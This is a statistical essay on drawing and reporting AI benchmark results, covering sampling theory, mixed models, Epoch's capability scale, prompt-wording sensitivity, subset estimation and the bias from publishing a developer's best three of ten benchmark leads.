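In 1929 the statisticians Gini and Galvani selected 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages matched the national figures on seven important variables. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the sample differed greatly from the national figures on other variables. He argued for selecting at random and judging an estimate by how it would vary over all the samples that could have been drawn, which is called *design-based* inference. It is attractive because it needs no assumption about how the districts resemble each other. In the benchmark example, the five possible draws average 66, the suite mean, so the drawn score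 is an unbiased estimate of that mean. The same would be true of any five scores.

R. A. Fisher disagreed at the time. According to Valliant (2025), he thought randomisation was good for designing a study but not for analysing its results, and Barker's die illustrates the same point.

V. P. Godambe raised a more damaging objection. Suppose she draws mathematics and measures its true score, 80, exactly. The probability of this result is one fifth whether the true scores on the other four benchmarks are 90, 70, 60 and 30 or all zero, so every possible set of scores for the benchmarks she didn't run has the same likelihood. *A New Approach to Sampling from Finite Populations. II Distribution-Free Sufficiency* (Godambe, 1966) derives this likelihood for sample surveys, and *Empirical Likelihood Methods for Sample Survey Data* (Rao, 2004) describes it as "flat". Anyone who relies on likelihood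 alone therefore learns nothing from a random sample about the units outside it.

Hartley and Rao got round this in 1968 by discarding the labels. If the evaluator ignores which benchmark she ran, she knows only that one drawn at random from five scored 80. The chance of that result is 100% if all five true scores are 80 and 20% if only one is, so the first possibility now has five times the likelihood of the second. The best estimate of the suite mean becomes 80, the same as the design-based estimate. Rao considers the lost information negligible if there is no evidence that the labels are related to the values. Benchmarks usually do provide such evidence, since anyone who knows Humanity's Last Exam expects a lower score on it than on GPQA Diamond.

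The most famous attack on design-based inference is *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing just one. Three years ago one elephant, Sambo, was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a deliberate choice can't give an unbiased estimate. They agree on a random draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4900.

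Sambo is selected, and the owner is happy to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. But the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each measured weight by that elephant's chance of selection, and he loses his job over it. It estimates the whole herd's weight at 100/99 of Sambo's. If the big elephant Jumbo had been selected, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

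His estimator is unbiased because the rare enormous estimates balance the usual tiny one. But *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the true total in every possible sample, whereas the owner's method would have come close. The same happens in our suite if we draw coding with probability 96% and each other benchmark with probability 1%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the suite mean is then 14.6 if we draw coding and between 600 and 1,800 if we draw anything else. Weighted by probability, these estimates average 66, the true suite mean, but a sensible evaluator who drew coding would simply report its score of 70.

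Basu's plan is deliberately absurd, though. The estimator works well when the chance of selection is roughly proportional to the value being measured, but his statistician gave one middle-sized elephant nearly all of the chance. He also ignored the old weights, which would have let him sensibly estimate the herd's total weight from whichever elephant was selected.

An evaluator can use older results in the same way. Suppose the previous version of the model scored 84, 71, 66, 49 and 25 on the five benchmarks, a mean of 59. She draws one benchmark, measures how much the new version has gained on it, and adds the gain to 59. Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimate*, and Brewer notes that a standard textbook included it in 1953. The gains are 6, 9, 4, 11 and 5 points, so her estimate will be 65, 68, 63, 70 or 64. The random draw keeps the estimate unbiased even if the old scores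 predict the new ones poorly. Its standard deviation has fallen from 20.6 points to 2.6, but only because the gains are similar across benchmarks.

Richard Royall wanted to go further and drop the sampling design from the analysis. In his *model-based* approach, the statistician assumes a statistical model relating the quantity of interest to something already known about every unit, fits it to the sample, and uses it to predict the quantity for the units outside the sample. In 1970 he argued that the best sample was whichever one suited the assumed relationship, which typically meant the largest units. By 1973 he had withdrawn this advice in favour of samples that resemble the population on the known quantity. In a later example about hospitals, he calculated that sampling the largest ones gives the smallest error under his model, but warned that this is often unwise because the model may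 be wrong.

Defenders of random sampling criticized this weakness. In 1983 Hansen, Madow and Tepping showed that the results could be substantially distorted if the data departed from Royall's model, even when the departure was too small for most checks to detect. Brewer thinks the obvious reply is that a balanced sample would have prevented the distortion. He prefers to combine the approaches, because a model is most useful when the sample is small and the sampling design gives more protection as the sample grows.

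When only one benchmark is drawn from five, the design-based guarantee is true but nearly useless. It concerns an average over repeated draws that nobody will make, and the spread of those draws can't be estimated from one score. The evaluator therefore needs some assumption about how the benchmarks relate, and should state it. A random draw is still worth making because, as Rao notes of random sampling generally, it keeps personal bias out of the selection.

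She should also publish how she made the draw. Sugden and Smith (1984) showed that a sampling design which an analyst could ignore if she knew all of it may become informative when she knows only part of it. For example, if the draw favoured hard benchmarks, a reader told only that the model scored 30% on "a randomly drawn benchmark" will probably underestimate the model.

### NIST's mixed model

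The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy raises the same issue one level down, among the items of a single benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the February 2026 NIST report known as AI 800-3, tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). They compared ordinary averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, such a model gives language model *m* a probability of answering item *i* correctly of

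$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_m-d_i)}},\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

where *a* is ability and *d* is difficulty. It is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed unknown and the difficulties as random draws from a wider pool. The variance τ² measures how much items differ in difficulty, so it does for items what the between-component variance does for benchmarks.

NIST compared the methods on GPQA Diamond. All of them gave similar accuracy estimates, but their intervals differed. The simplest method averages the results and divides their standard deviation by √*n*. Its intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy because they allowed for drawing new questions, although the questions were fixed. A method that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts gave much narrower intervals.

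For generalized accuracy, the simple method was valid but had the widest intervals. Repeated attempts at each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. But the mixed model needs more assumptions about the data, and Keller and colleagues claim the extra precision only when those assumptions hold. They provide some ways to check whether they do.

The mixed model also shows where a score's uncertainty comes from. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data ("Penguins in a Table") and one about whether arguments are logically valid ("Formal Fallacies"). The models were fairly consistent on any given question in the table task and less so in the logic task, but their results varied more between questions in the table task. So despite the similar scores, an evaluator with spare budget would gain relatively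 more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating questions in the logic task.

In the five-benchmark example, generalized accuracy corresponds to the four-point margin around 80 in mathematics. A claim about the suite needs another level in the model, with a random effect for each benchmark. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) covers generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing for separating several sources of error like this. Variation between benchmarks is hard to estimate because there are usually hundreds of items but only a few benchmarks. If true scores follow a normal distribution, our five benchmarks narrow its standard deviation only to between about 14 and 66 points.

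### Epoch's capability model

Some of the spread between benchmarks is predictable, since every model tends to score lower on the harder ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that model *m* will score

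$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

on benchmark *b*. *C* is the model's capability and *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is lower when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

The formula resembles NIST's, but it uses whole-benchmark scores because item-level results are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The units are arbitrary, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

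If we know a benchmark's difficulty and slope from other models, we can run the formula backwards and turn one score into a capability:

$$C_m=D_b+\frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

Suppose all five benchmarks in our suite have a slope of 1, and the formula fits them exactly. A score of 80 in mathematics puts the model 1.39 units above that benchmark's difficulty. From this and the difficulties of the other four benchmarks, which were not run, the formula predicts scores of 90, 70, 60 and 30 on them. The standard error for the suite mean falls from 20.7 points to 2.3.

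The real fit isn't nearly that good. Its mean squared error is 0.0098, so a typical prediction misses by about 10 percentage points. If we allow for independent misses of that size on all five benchmarks, the standard error for the suite mean is roughly 10 points, still about half of what it was under random sampling alone.

Some of the misses are systematic, because a single number can't represent a model that is unusually good at one thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An evaluator who drew only the coding benchmark would overestimate Claude's score on the image benchmark.

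Ho and colleagues also checked how well their combined measure of capability predicts a separate measure, the *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate drops below a set level. Among models left out of the fit, the combined measure accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath alone accounted for 97%, but with only about ten models. A single benchmark can therefore predict the time horizon fairly well, though usually less well than many benchmarks together.

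### A score of 98%

The formula also shows why a very high score is weak evidence of how capable a model is. On a benchmark with 400 items and a slope of 1, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of 45% to 55%, which places the model's capability within 0.2 units of the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 98% has a narrower interval, from 96.6% to 99.4%, but the curve is almost flat there, so the interval corresponds to capabilities from 3.3 to 5.1 units above the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so this range covers more than three years of progress.

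Even the upper limit on a model's capability disappears if the answer key contains mistakes. If the key is wrong on 2% of the items, a perfect model would score about 98%, so we learn from a score of 98% only that the model is at least fairly capable. A score of 0% sets an upper limit but no lower one. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

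A benchmark drawn at random may well be too easy or too hard for the model. Its score then measures performance on that benchmark very precisely but gives almost no evidence of how the model compares with its rivals.

### Dropping benchmarks at random

An estimate of capability can also depend on which benchmarks went into the fit. To test this, Ho and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random, and recalculated the yearly gain in capability. The median gain was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

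So the trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But a trend is easier to estimate than a single model's capability, because it averages over many models, and a benchmark that overstates one model's capability may understate another's. The reported result doesn't show how much removing benchmarks changed the estimate for any individual model.

The check also can't detect a bias that the whole collection shares. Epoch gave priority to benchmarks that were widely used, economically relevant and not yet too easy, rather than sampling at random from everything an AI system might do. Ho and colleagues think the resulting collection of 38 probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random subset of it will usually lean the same way. A further check addresses selective reporting by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report with ones they don't.

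The gaps in the data also follow a pattern. Truong and Koyejo cite LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that has grown over time. Its table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full, and most of the gaps are for older models, which tend to be weaker. Simply averaging each model's available results would compare older and newer models on different sets of problems. A formula that includes difficulty can correct for this if enough models share the same benchmarks.

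What counts as one benchmark is partly arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit without adding any questions. A plain average has the same weakness. If the publisher of the image benchmark in our suite released it as two benchmarks, each with a true score of 30, the suite mean would fall from 66 to 60 with no change in the model.

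## One prompt set drawn at random from many

An evaluator usually turns benchmark items into prompts with a *template*, a fixed text with a gap for the question. Putting all the items through one template gives one *prompt set*, so the same 1,000 questions can produce hundreds of prompt sets with different templates. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares five templates for each kind of task. For multiple-choice reasoning questions, one includes an instruction to give "only the letter of the correct option", while another has no instruction and just puts "The answer is:" after the question.

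Drawing a prompt set at random is like drawing a benchmark at random, because the model's true score varies across prompt sets as it does across benchmarks. But when a model scores 90 on a science benchmark and 30 on an image benchmark, the gap probably reflects a real difference in what it can do, whereas two wordings of the same question are meant to test the same skill. If a model scores 80% with one wording and 70% with the other, anyone measuring that skill would want to average out the difference.

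Two of the five templates above do more than reword the question. One shows the model three solved examples first, and the other tells it to think step by step. Both give the model help, so they are closer to a change of tools or software than to a paraphrase.

Variation in wording also matters in itself if users will encounter it. People phrase their questions to a chatbot differently, so its developer should care how well it responds to an unlucky phrasing. But a company that builds one fixed template into its software can choose the template that works best.

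### The first measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label like "Answer". For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the *spread*, the gap between the best and worst formats' scores. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

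The spread between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow as more formats are tried, so it isn't the uncertainty of a single score. If scores are normally distributed, the spread across ten formats averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Drawing the format at random as well raises the standard error to about 2.9 points, so the format contributes more uncertainty than the choice of questions.

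The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions given to models. They had a language model write the paraphrases, checked them by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. In a request for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. Using the same wording for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, since that wording may suit one model better than the others.

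Mizrahi and colleagues compared all the wordings of each task at once and found strong agreement on how the models ranked for only two of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. For 15 of the 25, they also found two wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This second result is weaker evidence, because the most opposed pair would disagree partly by chance. A task with 175 wordings has more than 15,000 pairs, and each wording was tried on only 100 items.

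In their tests of OpenAI models, they averaged over wordings by drawing a new paraphrase at random for every item. One pass takes about as much computing as an ordinary run. In the example above, this would bring the standard error for average accuracy over all the wordings back down from 2.9 points to 1.5.

### Crude marking

Some of this sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B", and took the most probable one as its choice, without having it write an answer. This can misjudge a model that would have written the right answer in another form. Other researchers let the model write freely but accept only an exact match.

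Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates. They marked the answers by conventional methods where these existed, and also with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma-2 scores across templates was 28 points under conventional marking and 0.5 points under the judge. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where conventional marking already recognised equivalent expressions.

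Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers. These markers gave the same verdict under all twelve templates for 73% of the questions, which the paper takes as evidence that templates hardly matter. I think the result is more mixed. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%, so Gemma-2 got nearly half of the sampled questions right under some templates and wrong under others. Such changes can cancel out in a benchmark average, but they still affect someone who asks one question. Even with the judge, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA Diamond had an average correlation of 0.50.

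### Rewording the questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased the questions themselves rather than changing the template, using MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell for every model it lists, by between 3.3 and 6.4 points. GPT-4.1 went from 94.0% to 89.7%, and the two small models tested with and without extended reasoning lost about five points either way.

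Ordinary noise would have raised some of these scores, but they all fell. So either some of the paraphrases damaged the problems, or the models do better on the published wording, perhaps because it appeared in their training data. The original score would be sound in the first case and too high in the second.

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve meaning can lower average performance by up to about 21%, and that the best commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably help. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies how rewording an instruction affects models' ratings of how well a robot followed it. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's ratings more stable but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable. Better marking has removed much of the sensitivity to templates, but fairly recent models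 are still sensitive to the wording of the task.

### Estimating the spread from few runs

Running every item through 100 templates costs 100 times as much as an ordinary test. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a cheaper method called PromptEval. Imagine a table with a row for each template and a column for each item, where a cell contains 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. PromptEval runs a few of the cells and predicts the rest:

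1. It picks cells at random, but keeps the number of cells per template and per item roughly equal.
2. It fits a formula of the same form as NIST's mixed model to the observed cells. A number for how well each template works takes the place of the model's ability, and each item again has its own difficulty.
3. For each template, it combines the observed answers with the predicted probabilities for the empty cells, which gives an estimated score.
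4. It reads the median and other percentiles off the list of estimated scores.

Suppose template A scores 7 out of 10 and template B scores 5 out of 10, on different items. If the other templates averaged 80% on A's items but only 40% on B's, then B is probably the better template despite its lower score. The formula adjusts for this difference in difficulty, which a plain average ignores. More elaborate versions also use the text of the templates, assuming that similar ones tend to perform similarly.

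Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They had full results for 15 open models with 100 templates, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. For a single subject, 200 cells, or two questions per template, were enough for a good estimate of the median, though the extremes needed more. Running 200 cells takes fewer runs than asking every question in the subject once.

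Scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Results from one template are therefore fairly reliable for claims about MMLU as a whole, but not for claims about a model's knowledge of one subject, such as law.

Polo and colleagues suggest reporting different percentiles for different readers. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile describes what a skilled prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th describes what a user without that skill might get. All three percentiles describe performance across the templates the evaluator supplied. The formula also gives each template a single number, so it can miss a wording that helps with only one kind of question.

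### A random subset of the items

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) claimed that 100 carefully chosen items are enough to estimate a model's score on all 14,000 in MMLU. Methods of this kind use results from *source models*, which have already been run on the full benchmark, to choose informative items or to learn how results on a few items relate to the full score.

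Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the source models. In the other, the source models were the weaker half and the new models were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

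| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT (chosen items, from *tinyBenchmarks*) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (random sample with correction) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With similar models, regression on a random sample beat GP-IRT, so the success of these methods didn't depend on careful item selection. Choosing representative items and taking a weighted average, without regression, did no better than the plain average.

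With stronger models, the regression failed badly. It had been fitted on weak models to predict a full score from the pattern of answers on 50 items, and was then applied to models better than any in that group. Using more items barely helped. The plain average uses no data from other models, so it can't fail in this way. The second experiment is closer to real use, since people mostly run benchmarks on new models that they expect to be better than the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found much the same in a similar test, where the average on randomly drawn items beat every other method except AIPW.

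AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) still works because it uses the source models only to correct the new model's score on the drawn items. Suppose a new model gets 60% on 50 random items. A regression predicts 66% on those items and 62% on the whole benchmark, which suggests that the draw was four points too easy, so the estimate becomes 56%. This is again the difference estimate from survey sampling, so the random draw protects it from bias even if the predictions are poor. The gain is small, though, and almost disappeared with 200 items.

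The plain average also has a weakness, because it changes from draw to draw, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) emphasises. An average error of 4.8 points means that roughly one draw in twenty is off by 12 points or more. An evaluator who redraws until she likes the result loses the protection of random selection.

### Public seeds and fresh seeds

In some tests, a program writes the items by filling in numbers, names or data at random. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices, so the same seed always produces the same items, and a new seed produces new items of the same kind. An evaluator can publish some seeds so that others can check her results, and keep other seeds secret or draw them later.

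If she drew both sets of seeds at random from the same program, a model that has seen neither should do about equally well on both. A clearly higher score on the public seeds suggests an advantage specific to those items, which may have been in the model's training data or used by a developer to tune the prompts. In either case, the fresh seeds give the better estimate of how the model handles new tasks of this kind.

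The gap between the public and fresh scores has to be larger than chance would explain. Suppose a model scores 70% on 400 public items and 64% on 400 fresh ones. The 6-point gap has a standard error of 3.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 12.5 points. With 1,600 items in each set, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points. If each seed generates a whole dataset with many questions about it, answers within a seed aren't independent, so the evaluator needs many seeds as well as many questions.

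The public seeds may also be a little easier by chance. To check this, she can run an older model, trained before anyone published the seeds, on both sets. If it shows the same gap, memorisation isn't the explanation.

Matching scores on public and fresh seeds are harder to interpret than a gap. A developer could train a model on thousands of other items from the same program, which would raise both scores. The scores would then match, and both would overstate how well the model does on tasks the program can't generate.

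### Failure as evidence of inability

So far the claim has been about average accuracy. If an evaluator instead wants to claim that a model cannot do a task at all, one randomly drawn prompt set gives her very little evidence.

Suppose a model has an ability that only one prompt set in ten would reveal. A single random draw misses it 90% of the time. With *n* independent draws, the chance of missing it every time is 0.9 to the power *n*, and she needs this to be at most 5%:

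$$0.9^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28.4$$

So she needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of finding the ability. If she draws without repeats from a list of 100 prompt sets, 25 are enough.

| Share of prompt sets that reveal the ability | Chance that one draw misses it | Independent draws for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
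| 1% | 99% | 299 |

The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. A model without the ability always fails, and a model with it fails on 90% of draws. One failure is therefore only 1.1 times as probable when the ability is absent as when it is present, which is almost no evidence. After 29 failures in a row, the ratio is about 21.

In practice she doesn't know what share of prompt sets are revealing, but she can use her results to put an upper limit on it. If ten independent draws all fail, the share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If 100 draws all fail, the limit is about 3%.

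These figures apply only to the collection she drew from. If the model needs a worked example and none of the templates includes one, the ability won't show up however many she draws. It is also easy to end up with prompts that aren't independent. Thirty light paraphrases of one bad instruction may all fail for the same reason, and then they count as little more than one draw.

A model that reliably succeeds with one reasonable wording can do the task, however often other wordings fail, so the average over prompt sets is the wrong figure for showing that a model can't do something. Mizrahi and colleagues tested models on a task that involves picking which of two words rhymes with a third. With their best wordings, the open models Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B got 74% right, but their averages over all the wordings were 17% and 15%. Guessing would give 50%, so the averages were probably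 this low because the models often failed to give either word in a form that the marking accepted, not because they couldn't recognise rhymes. An evaluator who drew one wording at random could easily have concluded that they couldn't.

The best result needs its own check, because the more wordings are tried, the more likely one is to score well by luck. A model that only guessed on 100 two-choice questions, under each of 240 wordings, would score about 64% with the best one. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the winning wording on new items. If the model still does well, it has the ability despite its earlier failures.

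To support a claim that a model can't do a task, then, a deliberate search for good prompts is usually better than a random draw. In their tests of OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried all the paraphrases on ten items, tried the best 100 on another ten, and ran the best ten on the remaining items. With the wordings they found, the older model text-davinci-002 scored above 90% on eight of ten tasks. A failure after a search like this is stronger evidence of inability than one on a single randomly drawn prompt set, but its strength depends on how good the search was, so no simple formula gives it.

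## Ten benchmarks run, three published

So far, the benchmark or the wording was picked at random, but a developer usually sees its results before deciding which to publish. An invented case shows how much this matters, because we can set the true answer in advance.

A developer runs its new model and a rival's model on ten benchmarks and records its *lead* on each, which is its model's score minus the rival's. The two models are equally good on average, so the mean lead over the wider pool of such benchmarks, μ, is zero. The leads are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points that includes both real differences between benchmarks and chance in which items were selected. The developer publishes the three largest leads.

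On average, the largest of ten such leads is 6.2 points, the second 4.0 and the third 2.6, so publishing those three gives an average lead of about 4.3 points. If the three benchmarks were drawn at random, the lead would average zero. The new model beats its rival on all three published benchmarks about 95% of the time, because it only has to win at least three of the ten, with an even chance on each. With a random draw, it would win all three one time in eight. Every published figure is correct and is good evidence about its own benchmark.

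### The likelihood of a top three

A reader has to work backwards from the table to μ. Suppose the published leads are 7, 5 and 3 points.

If chance picked the three benchmarks, the likelihood is

$$L(\mu)=\tfrac{1}{120}\,f(7)\,f(5)\,f(3)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the height at *x* of a normal curve centred on μ with a standard deviation of 4. There are 120 ways to choose three benchmarks from ten, and a random draw gives each the same probability. That constant cancels, as the coin toss did, and the estimate of μ is the plain average, 5 points. Its standard error is 4/√3, or 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5 and the new model looks better than its rival.

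If the three are the largest of ten, the reader also knows something about the other seven, which is that none of them exceeded 3. Writing *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ for the published leads in descending order, and *F*(*x*) for the probability that a lead falls below *x*, the likelihood becomes

$$L(\mu)=720\,f(x_1)\,f(x_2)\,f(x_3)\,F(x_3)^7$$

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives the general formula for the *n* highest of *k* draws, and this is the case of three from ten. The three *f* terms are the same as before. Each of the seven unpublished leads falls below *x*₃ with probability *F*(*x*₃), and these probabilities multiply because the leads are independent. The 720 is 10 × 9 × 8, the number of ways to choose which benchmark came first, second and third. It doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels too.

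The new factor, *F*(3)⁷, does depend on μ, and strongly:

| Mean lead μ | Fit to 7, 5 and 3 (best = 1) | Chance that seven other leads are all below 3 | Likelihood (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.92 |
| 0.65 | 0.17 | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.8% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.02 |

A mean lead of 5 fits the published figures best. But if μ were 5, most of the other seven leads would also have been above 3, and the chance of all seven falling below 3 is about one in 3,800. The three published leads alone favour a mean of 5 over zero by about 10 to 1, but including the seven unpublished ones shifts the evidence to about 60 to 1 in favour of zero.

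To find the peak exactly, we set the slope of the log-likelihood to zero, which gives

$$\mu=5-\frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{3-\mu}{4}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The solution is μ = 0.65, so the estimate falls from 5 points to about 0.7. There is a simple way to check it. If μ is 0.65, leads that fall below 3 average −1.2 points. Seven of those sum to −8.5, the published three sum to 15, and the average of all ten is again 0.65.

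The 95% interval is now roughly −2.4 to 3.7, which includes zero and excludes 5. The correction depends on the assumed standard deviation of 4 points. With 2 points the estimate would be 2.3, and with 6 it would be −1.0. A reader who knows only that the developer picked its best results should expect the true lead to be smaller than the published one, but can't say how much smaller without knowing the standard deviation and the number of tests.

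### Ignorable selection

Both likelihoods have the same structure:

$$L(\mu)=\underbrace{P(\text{published results}\mid\mu)}_{\text{face value}}\times\underbrace{P(\text{these get published}\mid\text{their values},\,\mu)}_{\text{selection}}$$

The selection factor is 1/120 for the random draw and *F*(3)⁷ for the top three. If this factor is the same for every μ, a reader who relies on likelihood can drop it, and selection is ignorable for her. In 1977 the statisticians Philip Dawid and James Dickey studied selectively reported data this way. They called the other factor the *face-value likelihood* and worked out when it needs no correction.

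*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives general conditions under which an analysis can ignore how data came to be missing. Here the missing data are the seven unpublished leads. They are *missing at random* if, given the published leads, the probability that these seven would be missing doesn't depend on their values. A random draw meets this condition. Publishing the top three doesn't, because if one of the missing leads had been 6, the developer would have published it in place of the 3.

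Rubin's second condition is that whatever determines which scores are missing is *distinct* from the unknown μ, so that learning how the developer selects scores would give us no information about μ. Suppose developers with strong models tend to publish more scores, but choose which ones by lottery. The lottery doesn't depend on the results, but the condition still fails because the number of scores published is evidence about the model.

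These two conditions are enough for someone who uses likelihood or Bayesian methods. For frequentist calculations, Rubin also required the data to be *observed at random*, meaning that the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the published values either. This extra condition matters if a developer runs one benchmark, stops if its model leads, and otherwise runs a second and publishes both. The decision to stop depends only on a published result, so the likelihood needs no correction. But if the models are equal, the average published lead is 0.8 points rather than zero. The two schools disagree about this case for the same reason they disagree about the stopping test.

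When a developer publishes only the three largest of its ten leads, neither school can take them at face value. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, describe the general rule that an analysis of incomplete data should account for which values are missing as well as the values observed, unless the selection is ignorable.

### Why conditionality doesn't cover the choice

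The ten benchmarks are interchangeable in this example, so each of the 120 possible sets of three is equally likely to have the highest scores, whatever μ is. The identity of the published set is therefore ancillary, like the result of a coin toss. The conditionality principle lets a reader ignore the coin toss that picked a test, so it is tempting to apply it here too.

A reader may condition on which benchmarks the developer published, but should then compare the result with other cases in which ten benchmarks were run and the same three came out on top, not with an experiment that ran only three. Suppose the three were mathematics, coding and law. Among all the repetitions in which those three come out on top, their average lead is still 4.3 points when the models are equal.

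In Birnbaum's mixture experiment, chance picks the component before anyone runs it. Here the developer ran all ten benchmarks, then chose which three to publish based on the results. No separate three-benchmark experiment took place, so the conditionality principle doesn't justify analyzing the three scores as if one had.

### Choices made before the results

Many ways of choosing benchmarks fall between a random draw and a search for the best results. A developer might run only the three cheapest of the ten benchmarks and publish all three scores. If a benchmark's cost is unrelated to the size of the lead, the selection factor is constant and the reader can ignore it.

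Cost often affects which benchmarks a developer reports. Short question-and-answer tests are cheap, while tests that have a model work for hours with software tools are expensive, and a model may lead on one kind and trail on the other. A reader who knows the costs can still ignore how the benchmarks were selected if her analysis lets the lead vary with cost. She can then use three cheap benchmarks to estimate the lead on cheap benchmarks, but she needs a further assumption to estimate it on expensive ones. If the developer also abandons expensive runs that start badly, the selection depends on unpublished results as well as cost.

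A developer's private knowledge is harder for readers to allow for. Suppose the developer trained its model mainly on code, expects it to do well on coding benchmarks, and chooses three of those before running anything. It then publishes all three results. The choice still favours benchmarks where the model has a high lead, because the developer used information about the leads that the reader doesn't have.

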